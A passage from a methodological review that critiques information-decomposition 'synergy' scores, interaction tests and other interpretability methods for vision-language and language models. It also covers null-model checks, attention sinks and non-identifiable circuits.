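For the two independent bits that keep their values, Ψ depends on the choice of V. If V lists both bits, Ψ is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is the sensible answer. If V records whether the bits differ, Ψ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. According to the guidelines, when the individual parts contribute nothing to the sum, as here, a positive Ψ reflects the choice of V and not synergy.

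Riedl and Rosas reply to the objection that simpler measures would do. They agree that the full decomposition is demanding and needs a lot of data, and they don't want it to replace established methods. They think its main value is in stating precisely what the simpler tests capture. This claim is more modest than saying that a synergy score measures integration, and the worked cases support it. The concepts of redundancy, unique information and synergy let us explain what is wrong with the list example.

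Riedl and Rosas conjecture that language models fail at some easy-looking tasks because the answer depends on several facts jointly. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance favours walking, and only someone who connects it with the purpose of the trip will realise that the car has to come too. They propose to test the conjecture by calculating the synergy between the facts in a task, with the correct answer as the target, and checking whether accuracy falls as synergy rises, after allowing for how difficult people find the task. This would bring the method closer to the lighthouse question, which would score one bit. The synergy score would measure how much integration a question requires, and the model's answers would show whether it managed that integration.

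## Separating image, text and their combination

The synergy scores for attention heads measure how well two heads predict their own next state. The decomposition is more relevant to integration when its inputs are real sources, such as an image and a text, and its target is the model's answer. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applies this version to 26 models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters.

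### How the 26-model study works

The researchers used four sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench covers general reasoning about images, POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, Reefknot covers relations between objects, and PMC-VQA is medical.

Each model processes every question three times: once normally, once with noise in place of the image and once with noise in place of the text. The noise replaces the embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of image or text as they enter the language model. It has the same mean and spread as real embeddings in every coordinate, so it removes the content without changing the scale. Each run yields a probability for every answer option. If the options' combined score is below 0.3, the researchers give every option the same probability.

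These probabilities go into an estimator from *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023), along with the average image embedding and the average text embedding for each question. The estimator trains small neural networks to find an imaginary distribution in which each input keeps its real relation to the answer, but the two inputs together carry as little information about it as possible. Synergy is the information that disappears:

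Synergy = real information from both inputs − smallest possible information from both

This rule correctly gives zero synergy for the list of two independent bits. The two inputs' relations to the list already fix the whole distribution, so no information can disappear. For exclusive-or, all the information can disappear, so synergy is still one bit.

Apart from a separate analysis of layers, the study mostly measures how outputs change when the inputs change, rather than what happens inside the network. Even the embeddings seem to have little effect on the scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 1.112 bits of synergy on MMBench whether the researchers averaged its embeddings or summarised them in either of two other ways. On PMC-VQA, the information unique to the text also stayed the same to three decimals in each of the four models they checked. Xiu and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also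 suggests that the scores come almost entirely from the answer probabilities.

### When the question is one of the sources

The "text" in this study includes the question and the answer options, so a model given only the image has little basis for an answer. Xiu and colleagues show a Reefknot example in which all four models, given only the image, assigned each of the four options a probability of 0.25.

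This affects what synergy means. Under the decomposition,

Unq(image) + Syn = I(image; answer | text),

where the right side is what the image adds once the text is known. The information unique to the image was consistently small, so synergy is close to the whole of what the image adds. A high score shows that the image influenced the answer, but not that the image and the text each supplied a fact.

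Suppose a photo shows a lighthouse with either a red or a green door, and the question asks for the door's colour. Red is option A in half the prompts and option B in the other half. Neither the photo nor the text alone determines the correct letter, but together they do. This is exclusive-or again, with one bit of synergy, although the model only has to identify the colour and find the matching letter. A two-option question that required it to recognise the lighthouse and look up the designer in a passage would also have at most one bit of synergy.

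The information unique to the text also includes more than "language-side knowledge". It covers anything in the text that predicts the model's choice, such as the length of the options if the model prefers the longest one. On PMC-VQA, Gemma3-4B had 1.864 bits of this information, out of a maximum of 2 bits for four options. The text alone almost determined the model's answers, but the model may not have been using medical knowledge.

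One of the study's examples comes closer to showing the difference between selection and integration. All four models correctly identified Massachusetts on a map. From the text alone, Gemma strongly favoured "Vermont". Adding the map corrected this, and the estimator found no synergy. Xiu and colleagues distinguish models that fuse their inputs from models that arbitrate between conflicting beliefs, as Gemma seems to do here. The distinction is useful, but scores for single questions are hard to trust. In the Reefknot example, the estimator assigned the image 0.57 bits of unique information for Gemma, even though the image alone left all the options equally likely.

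### Synergy and accuracy

Xiu and colleagues ranked the 26 models by each measure and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Question set | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Total information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.750 | 0.194 | 0.632 | 0.809 |
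| POPE | 0.742 | −0.009 | 0.157 | 0.744 |
| Reefknot | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.266 | 0.459 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.559 | 0.400 |

They call MMBench and POPE "synergy-driven" and the other two sets "knowledge-driven". The correlation between synergy and accuracy on Reefknot was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.073), and on PMC-VQA, total information tracked accuracy better than synergy did.

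The estimator doesn't use the correct answers. If a model swapped A and B in every answer, its synergy would stay the same but its accuracy would collapse. The correlations must therefore come from something that real models with high synergy happen to share, possibly that they follow instructions. Xiu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the first token was the right letter, so a model that replied in a full sentence got no credit. Such a model may also give the listed options low scores, and the 0.3 cut-off would then make its probabilities equal and remove the information from them. Poor formatting could therefore lower both accuracy and synergy. InstructBLIP and Fuyu tended to reply in free-form text, so recomputing the correlations without them would be a simple check. Larger models may also do better on both measures, and models from one family are not independent data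 points.

Comparisons within families remove some of these differences. Xiu and colleagues compared small, medium and very large versions of five families on the two synergy-driven sets, for a total of ten steps up in size. Accuracy and synergy's share both rose in eight of them. The exceptions were the step from 3 to 7 billion parameters in Qwen2.5-VL, where accuracy rose by 1.3 points and synergy's share fell by 6.3, and the step from 7 to 72 billion in Qwen2-VL, where accuracy fell by 3.9 points and synergy's share rose by 0.4. Even where both rose, the amounts didn't match well. One step in LLaVA-OneVision raised synergy's share by 14.8 points and accuracy by 3.1, while one in InternVL3 raised them by 4.6 and 6.4.

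### How independent is the image-removal test?

To validate the scores, Xiu and colleagues removed the image and measured how much accuracy each model lost. Models with more synergy tended to lose more (last column of the table). They take this to confirm that synergy captures reliance on the image.

The two measures are likely to agree because both compare answers with and without the image. Synergy here is close to what the image adds given the text, and the estimator calculates it from runs in which noise replaces the image. The removal test deletes the image instead and measures accuracy rather than probabilities. It therefore shows that the result doesn't depend on one kind of masking, but it can't show that synergy measures more than the image's influence.

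A model's accuracy with images also limits how much accuracy it can lose without them. Suppose two models score 40% without images, but one scores 85% with them and the other 50%. The first loses 45 points and the second 10. Since accuracy already correlates with synergy, that alone would produce some correlation between synergy and the loss.

A more independent test would pair each of two images with each of two texts, as in the swapping test from the lighthouse question, so that every run includes an image. If synergy measures joint dependence, it should predict which models get all four versions right. The answer options would have to stay in a fixed order so that finding the right letter didn't count as combining sources.

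### Layers and training

In the layer analysis, Xiu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the model's internal activations at every layer and decomposed the resulting answer probabilities. Synergy typically appeared in the middle to late layers, often weakened near the output and then jumped at the final layer. Information unique to the text built up until the second-to-last layer and then dropped sharply, except in InternVL3-2B. They interpret the jump in synergy as a decisive fusion of image and text.

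Another explanation is that the logit lens is fully reliable only at the final layer. It gave no meaningful intermediate predictions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, so the researchers left out both models. In the other models, the image's influence may have been present in earlier layers in a form the lens couldn't decode. This may not be the full explanation, because the rise in text-unique information shows that the lens could decode something before the final layer. Repeating the analysis with a tuned lens would help test it.

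They also retrained LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes and saved four versions from each of its two training stages. Synergy and text-unique information both stayed low during the first stage, which trains only the component that translates image features for the language model. Both rose markedly during the second, which trains the language model to follow instructions about images. Synergy grew more in the 7-billion-parameter model, and text-unique information grew more in the 13-billion-parameter model.

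Xiu and colleagues conclude that fusion develops in the second stage, but the model also learns to answer in the requested form during that stage. A model that gives the listed options low scores will seem to have no information of any kind. This fits the results, since both quantities were low before the second stage and rose together during it. Tracking the total score of the options across the saved versions would show how much of the rise comes from learning the answer format.

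### Holding the question fixed

*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the image-and-text analysis on 20 models and six question sets and found broadly the same patterns. It used the same estimator and nearly the same masking, so the agreement shows that the results are reproducible but doesn't establish what they mean.

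Fang and colleagues changed the cut-off for undecided models because replacing probabilities abruptly can create differences between runs that are unrelated to the evidence. Under the old rule, with a cut-off of 0.3, a model whose options total 0.29 has all its probabilities replaced with equal ones. The new rule blends the original probabilities with equal ones in proportion to the shortfall, so the original distribution keeps a weight of about 97% in this example.

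Their main experiment avoids treating the question as a source. They studied models that take video, audio and text, kept the question in every run, and decomposed only what the video and audio add:

I(video, audio; answer | question)

Fang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni and one version of VITA-1.5 on questions about music videos. Even when questions were designed to require both video and audio, the answers depended mainly on information unique to one of them, usually the video. Tests that paired questions with the wrong video or audio supported this finding. The results aren't directly comparable with those of the 26-model study, which used different models and tasks. But they are consistent with the suspicion that much of the synergy between image and text arises because the image is useless without a question.

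They also kept the video and audio the same and reworded the question so that answering it took less joint reasoning. Synergy in the late layers changed with the wording. This kind of comparison is more informative than a correlation across models, because the model and the evidence stay fixed while the need for integration varies.

### Would adding the sources do as well?

A much older test, from *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020), directly checks whether a model needs to combine its inputs. It replaces the trained model's scores with the closest scores that a sum of separate image and text contributions could produce. If the replacement scores are just as accurate, the model's accuracy on that data doesn't depend on interactions between image and text.

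To build it, run the model on every image paired with every text, including pairs that don't belong together. Then, for each pair,

Additive score = average for this image + average for this text − overall average

The table applies this to two invented examples. In the first, a photo of a plaque names either Varga or Reke as a lighthouse's designer, and a passage gives both people's birthplaces in the original or swapped order. The score is for Lisbon minus Oslo. In the second, the photo shows a Portuguese or Norwegian flag, the caption is in Portuguese or Norwegian, and the score is for Portugal minus Norway.

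| Image | Text | Birthplace score | Additive version | Country score | Additive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2.75 |
| First | Second | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Second | First | −2 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Second | Second | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2.25 |

For the top country score, the averages are 2 for the image, 1 for the text and 0.25 overall, which gives an additive score of 2 + 1 − 0.25 = 2.75. The additive version of the country model makes the same choice every time. In the birthplace example, every average is zero, so every additive score is zero too. The swapping test for the two lighthouse passages uses the same arithmetic.

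Hessel and Lee first tried tasks that require interaction between image and text. On artificial data where the answer depended on multiplying image and text features, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. LXMERT, an image-and-text transformer, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, two question sets balanced to discourage shortcuts.

They then tested seven tasks involving social media posts, such as judging sentiment or predicting popularity. On six, the additive version did essentially as well as the original. For one set of tweets, a model that could use interactions between image and text reached 80.9% accuracy, its additive version reached 80.7%, and a linear model reached 76.1%. Almost all of the first model's advantage over the linear model must have come from something other than interactions, such as better use of each input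 separately. The models are old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but beating a linear model still doesn't show that a model combines image and text.

The additive test and the information decomposition can disagree, because information synergy can be high even when the underlying scores just add up. A sum can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one image bit and one text bit, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. One of the 14 is "yes only if both bits are 1", which a model can compute by adding one vote from each bit and requiring a total of two. For this function, the rule in the 26-model study would give 0.5 bits of synergy, as does the minimum rule.

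The result also depends on whether researchers measure scores or probabilities. The scores −4, −1, −1 and 2 are exactly additive, because the first and last sum to −2, as do the middle two. Converted to probabilities, they become about 0.02, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.88, which are not additive. Hessel and Lee used the scores.

The test is harder to apply to multiple-choice questions answered by letter. Option A means something different in each question, so averages across questions would be meaningless. Scoring the answer words instead would help, at least for questions that share the same possible answers. The test also takes a lot of computation, because 1,000 examples require a million runs. Hessel and Lee suggest using random samples of about 500 examples.

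### What followed the additive test

Later work often measures how large the interaction is, rather than whether the model stays accurate without it. One such measure, InterSHAP, compares a model's outputs when it is given both inputs, each input alone, and neither. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) applies it to models that predict the survival of brain cancer patients from tissue images and gene activity, and reports evidence that the models combine the two additively. The paper applies InterSHAP to the models' output before an exponential step, because that step would itself create interactions.

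In the paper's worked example, the output is 0.4 from the image alone, 0.6 from the genes alone and 1.05 from both. The combined output exceeds the sum of the other two by 0.05, which is 4.8% of the total. The paper gives 2.4% because it counts half of this excess as interaction and credits the other half to the image. Such percentages are therefore comparable only when researchers divide the excess in the same way.

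*MultiSHAP* (2025) works at a finer scale, masking random sets of image patches and text tokens to estimate which patch interacts with which word. Other researchers use interaction scores to judge training methods. In *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), a training objective meant to encourage synergy raised the InterSHAP score from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on the medical dataset MIMIC. The paper calls this strong evidence of richer interaction, but by the same measure, the separate contributions of individual modalities still accounted for more than 90% of the models' behaviour.

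*MSCR* (2026) pairs InterSHAP with a different check, which counts how often a model is right when separate predictors for each input are both wrong. A model can be right in these cases by only adding the scores from each input, so the count doesn't prove integration. Suppose the correct answer is green, and the image gives red, green and blue scores of 3, 2 and 0, while the audio gives them 0, 2 and 3. Red scores highest on the image and blue on the audio, but the sums are 3, 4 and 3, so the model picks green.

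### "Synergy heads" and hallucination

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, brought the masking approach back inside the network. They ran each attention head on four versions of the input, with real or noisy image tokens and real or noisy text tokens. They then compared the head's output vectors using a similarity that runs from 0 to 1:

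Image score = similarity(full, text masked) − similarity(full, both masked)
Text score = similarity(full, image masked) − similarity(full, both masked)

A third score, for synergy, is the total change minus the first two scores. Qin and colleagues say that it isn't a true measure of synergy, but that under certain assumptions it approximates synergy minus redundancy. They choose the "synergy heads" without using this score. After setting aside heads with little effect, they label a head "visual" or "language" if its balance between the first two scores is unusual for the model, and call the rest synergy heads.

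A head that only adds its inputs can be classed as a synergy head. Suppose it adds an image vector (1, 0, 0, 0) to a text vector (0, 1, 0, 0), and masking replaces these with (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) respectively. The full output has a similarity of 0.75 to the output with either input masked, and 0.5 to the output with both masked. The image and text scores are both 0.25, and the synergy score is 0. If most heads are similarly balanced, this one still counts as a synergy head. "Mixed heads" would be a more accurate name for the group.

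The main finding is that the balance in these heads shifted towards text when models hallucinated. The ratio of image to text was 0.43 to 0.54 for correct tokens and 0.28 to 0.62 for hallucinated ones. (By the paper's formula each pair should add up to 1, but neither does.) The shift persisted when the researchers used other kinds of masking, including real tokens from another example.

Qin and colleagues then rescaled the image and text contributions in these heads to reach a target balance. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the percentage of captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the picture fell from 51.0% to 36.9%. They argue that the balance is a cause of hallucination, because raising the image's share reduces hallucinations and lowering it can induce them.

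Their own figures complicate this. With the image's target share at 0.3, which they treat as a reduction from normal, the caption error rate was 39.0%, so most of the improvement had already appeared at that setting. Perhaps holding the balance steady matters more than moving it towards the image, or another part of the procedure helps. The method seems to reduce hallucinations, but the results concern how much each source contributes, not whether the model combines them.

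### Decomposing written reasoning

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) applied the decomposition to the steps a model writes before its answer. The inputs are the current step and everything before it, and the target is the final answer. If the current step mostly repeats information about the answer from earlier steps, redundancy should exceed both the current step's unique information and the synergy between the two inputs.

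A language model other than the reasoning model rewrites each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers. A separate text encoder turns the steps into vectors, and a clustering method sorts these into 10 groups. The researchers then estimate the decomposition from how often the groups occur together, without using any activations from the reasoning model. With 10 groups each for the earlier steps, the current step and the answer, there are 1,000 possible combinations, far more than 50 examples can cover.

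The number of groups affects the scores. In one problem, the synergy between the fourth step and the earlier ones was 0.118 with 10 groups, 0.217 with 15 and 0.335 with 20. Halder and colleagues note that the order of the components, which matters more for their purpose, mostly stayed the same. On a benchmark with human-readable labels for redundant steps, the method was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a simple text-similarity measure.

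They also report that repetition correlates with the length of the reasoning, at 0.95 for a DeepSeek-R1 model, 0.91 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1 on school-level word problems. But they score a solution by its number of repetitive steps, not the proportion. If every step after the first had a 30% chance of being flagged, a four-step solution would average 0.9 flags and a ten-step solution 2.7, even though the rate of repetition was the same. Averaging over groups of solutions with similar lengths, as they did, also tends to strengthen a correlation.

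Their standard example of synergy is a problem where one step calculates 3*x*, the next calculates 2*y*, and the answer is 3*x* + 2*y*. Both steps are necessary, so they are synergistic in the information-theoretic sense. But the answer is a sum, so 3*x* contributes the same amount whatever *y* is.

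## False signs of integration in activation data

Besides the weaknesses of each score described so far, some errors can affect any measurement of activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested a great many spots without correcting for matches that occur by chance.

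### Networks that have learned nothing

In place of the salmon, the paper uses BERT, an older language model, with random numbers instead of trained weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the token vectors of each sentence. Some features of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

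This is possible because a random network preserves some information about its input. The word "awful" gets the same random starting vector every time it occurs, and traces of that vector survive through the layers, so a probe can learn which traces go with bad reviews.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of error.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the settings or the number of tests | One head in a thousand looks special by chance |
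| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | A linear probe looks for information that the network stores in a nonlinear form |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits reproduce the same answers |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The measured quantity isn't what the claim is about | Researchers can read "Varga" from the activations and conclude that the model uses it |

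The random BERT result involves both estimation error and mismatch. There is estimation error because the correlations were deliberately left uncorrected for the number of tests, to show the effect of omitting that correction. There is mismatch because being able to read sentiment from a network's activations doesn't mean the network computed it.

To catch such cases, the paper proposes running the whole analysis again on random versions of the network. Suppose a probe on a trained model predicts with 71% accuracy whether the model will follow its passage. Compared with guessing, 71% on a thousand balanced questions would be overwhelming evidence. Now train the same probe on 19 networks with random weights, keeping the prompts and the labels from the trained model. If two of them reach 71% or more, then

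*p* = (1 + 2) ÷ (1 + 19) = 0.15.

The added 1s count the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the probe, the trained network would be one of 20 interchangeable networks, with a 3 in 20 chance of ranking in the top three. If no random network had reached 71%, *p* would be 1/20, or 0.05, which is the lowest value that 19 random networks can give. With 100 random networks, the lowest is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

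*Dead Salmons* applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly beat the random networks. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's activations, and here the random networks kept the trained word vectors. These vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the model did learn something about geography in its layers, but most of the information the probe used was already in the word vectors.

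BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Individual words reveal a lot about whether a review is positive, so a trained network has little room to do better. The paper suggests a contrasting task whose answer a linear probe can't get from the words alone. The four versions of the lighthouse passages would fit, because swapping the designers or the birthplaces only rearranges the same words. A probe on averaged word vectors would score 50%. A random network might do slightly better because its layers mix positions arbitrarily, so comparing against one would still be necessary.

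Random weights are only one choice of null model. Saved versions of the model from early in training show when a pattern appears. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used them to find that their synergistic core was absent at first. Randomizing a single layer tests whether that layer matters. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is overfitting. Rotating the activations at random shows how much a concentration score depends on the network's axes.

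### Readable features without training

More elaborate tools can also give misleading results on random networks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for a concept. They often have a second language model describe the direction, then check how well the description predicts where the direction is active.

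In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. In many settings, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The gap was widest in the smallest models. The score fell to near chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, so a high score seems to require a consistent vector for each word, but not that the network has learned anything.

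They did find that trained and random networks differ in how many different tokens a direction responds to. In trained networks, a direction in a later layer tends to respond to many, as a direction representing an abstract concept would. In random networks, directions at every depth mostly respond to one token or a handful. A direction that responds only to "Lisbon" is easy to describe, but finding one doesn't show whether the model connected Lisbon with the Marrick lighthouse.

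Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead.

| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from single directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
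| Changing one fact by editing activations | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the most lenient version, each direction starts at random and training can turn it by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, so calling these directions "random" is slightly unfair. The last row still matters for work on knowledge conflicts, because the companion paper to Zhao and colleagues' study used autoencoder features to push a model towards answering from its passage or from its memory, and success at such editing isn't good evidence that the model itself uses those features.

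Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. A study of integration looks for features that represent specific combinations of facts. Such features would presumably be rare, so an autoencoder could easily miss them.

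### Length, difficulty and model size

An activation score can also predict good answers because something else affects both the score and answer quality. One commonly suspected factor is answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested hallucination detectors, including two that use activations, on three sets of questions. Eigenscore measures how much the activations vary across several answers to the same question, and effective rank estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy. Each table cell gives the result for Llama-3.1-8B first and Mistral-7B second.

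| Detector | Correlation with answer length | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenscore | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.747 / 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.678 / 0.697 |
| Average length of the answers | – | 0.721 / 0.713 |

Counting words predicts errors about as well as analysing activations here. Length causes this problem only when it is related to both the errors and the score. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of hallucinated responses on one dataset rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest, but the uncertainty scores tested did not consistently depend on length.

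One remedy is to compare only answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted responses into four groups by length, and its hidden-state detector had an AUC between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group. For the longest tenth of responses, the AUC was 0.865, but with only 31 examples. Responses in the longest of the four groups ranged from 174 to 854 characters, so narrower groups would make a stricter test.

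The other remedy is statistical. Suppose that across a set of models, an activation score and answer quality correlate at 0.5, but each also correlates at 0.7 with model size. The partial correlation estimates what is left once size is taken out of both:

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) ÷ √[(1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)] = 0.01 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.02.

Almost none of the 0.5 correlation between the score and answer quality remains after controlling for model size. The correlation looked like evidence for the score, but it is what we would expect if bigger models both score higher and answer better.

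A partial correlation fully removes the effect of a common cause only if that cause is measured accurately. Parameter count is a rough stand-in for the things that come with size, such as more training data. If the recorded size correlates at only 0.9 with the true cause, each correlation of 0.7 shrinks to 0.63, and the same formula gives a partial correlation of 0.17. The score would then seem to have some value of its own when it has practically none.

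With only 26 models, as in Xiu and colleagues' study of images and text, a partial correlation of 0.02 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.4, which doesn't rule out a useful relationship. Also, if larger models answer better partly because they combine sources better, adjusting for model size removes some of the effect the researchers wanted to find.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) shows that the results of such an adjustment can vary. It tests a confidence score taken from the first token of an answer. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so the paper removes the effect of correctness and checks whether confidence still tracks length. For Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation between confidence and length went from −0.16 to −0.02. On TriviaQA it went only from −0.23 to −0.18, and the paper lists the remaining dependence as a limitation.

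Difficulty is harder to adjust for because it has no obvious unit. Jin and colleagues found correlations above 0.89 between concentration and difficulty across the five levels of a set of mathematics problems, but they describe the link as noisy for individual examples. A concentration score that separates easy and hard sets of questions might therefore still be useless for judging a single answer.

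Token frequency and position are easier to control through experimental design. If Lisbon is the right answer in half of the lighthouse prompts and Oslo in the other half, a score that only tracks the more common name will be right only half the time. Position matters because attention favours nearby text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B and found that, excluding a group of special tokens, about half of the attention stayed within 64 tokens. The passage closest to the question may therefore seem more important than it is, so researchers should run each question with the passages in both orders.

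### Attention sinks

The special tokens that Oskin set aside are attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention (60% of the total in Mistral-7B) but carry little information about the text. The most common sink is the first token of the prompt. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere.

These tokens also have very large activations. At layer 2 of the same model, the first token's vector was 614 times as long as the median token's, and the first newline's was 712 times as long. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how this happens. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it can attend only to itself. Attention then applies the same transformation to it in every prompt, which pushes its vector towards a direction that a feed-forward layer greatly amplifies. In nearly all the models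 tested, this happened whichever word came first. Full stops and newlines can behave similarly when heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) likewise argues that having no earlier tokens to attend to contributes to sinks, separately from the position code and the special start marker that many prompts begin with.

One huge vector can dominate any measure that covers a whole prompt. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the first has a vector of length 100 while the rest have vectors of length 1. The first token contributes 10,000 to the sum of squared lengths and the other 99 tokens contribute 99, so a single direction accounts for at least 99% of the total. A measure of how many directions the prompt uses will give a result close to one, whatever the other 99 tokens contain.

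In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this and tested it in Llama 3 8B. They measured the entropy of the activations across directions, which is near zero when one direction dominates. The entropy normally fell to 0.02 in the middle layers, but it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 when they removed the feed-forward update that inflates the first token's activation. The original drop therefore came mostly from the first token, and it would be a mistake to read it as a sign that the model was merging its sources into a compact summary.

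Attention scores can also mislead. Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token and 2.5% each on "Varga" in passage A and "Varga" in passage B. The entropy of its attention is 0.34 bits, which suggests that the head focuses on one token and obscures its equal attention to the two passages. Without the first token, the remaining attention is split evenly, and the entropy is 1 bit.

Attention sinks could also affect the output norms in the synergistic-core study. Sinks tend to contribute near-zero vectors, so a head that attends to one adds very little to the residual stream. A series of norms may therefore partly reflect when each head is idle. In Mistral-7B, the most idle quarter of heads put at least 90% of their attention on sinks for more than a fifth of the tokens.

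The simplest remedy is to remove the sinks and recalculate. Removing only the first token may not be enough, because a sink can move to another position, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out. Oskin excluded the start marker, the first 64 positions, all newlines and any token that took more than 5% of the attention. That works for text from novels in windows of 2,048 tokens, but excluding the first 64 positions would delete an entire 60-token lighthouse prompt. With short prompts, researchers would do better to identify the sinks using unrelated texts and report the score with and without them.

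Scores taken only from the last prompt token, such as Zhao and colleagues' concentration measures, don't include the first token's vector, but a few outlier coordinates in the last token's vector can still distort them.

### Several explanations that fit

Even when every common cause is controlled for, the data may support more than one account of what the network does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions and kept the networks small enough for them to check every possible explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, perfectly computed exclusive-or, which has the same structure as the lighthouse question.

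A network can build exclusive-or from simpler steps in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers tried two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both in the same network, each in several places. They also found many circuits, meaning subsets of the network's connections, that computed the function on their own, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. So we can be certain that a network depends on both inputs jointly without knowing how it combines them.

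*Dead Salmons* gives an even simpler case, in which two components both copy the input and the output is on if either component is on. A circuit with only the first component reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only the second. Collecting more data without intervening on the components can't show which explanation is right, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help because the two are the same size. But if we force the first component on while the input is off, the real output turns on, and the circuit without that component wrongly predicts that it will stay off. Forcing the second component on rules out the other circuit, so only the explanation with both components remains.

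Real language models are too large to check exhaustively, but researchers can repeat a search for a circuit and see whether the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for three standard language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

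| What changed between searches | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Examples resampled from the same dataset | 0.56 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 |

Two circuits with 100 connections each and an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 connections. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8. Resampling leaves out more than a third of the examples and repeats some of the rest, which may be why it gave less consistent circuits than new datasets did.

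Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. Seven combinations of settings were tried in the instruction-tuned Llama model, on a task of predicting a later year than the one in the prompt. Six of the resulting circuits matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% or 20% of inputs. One of these six was the most typical circuit, and the others' overlap with it was as low as 0.09.

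On another task, choosing the right person's name in a short story, the overlap fell as low as 0.07. Those circuits disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of inputs, so the search failed, and the low overlap isn't evidence that several good explanations exist. The researchers say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since limited data and approximations in the search can also cause instability.

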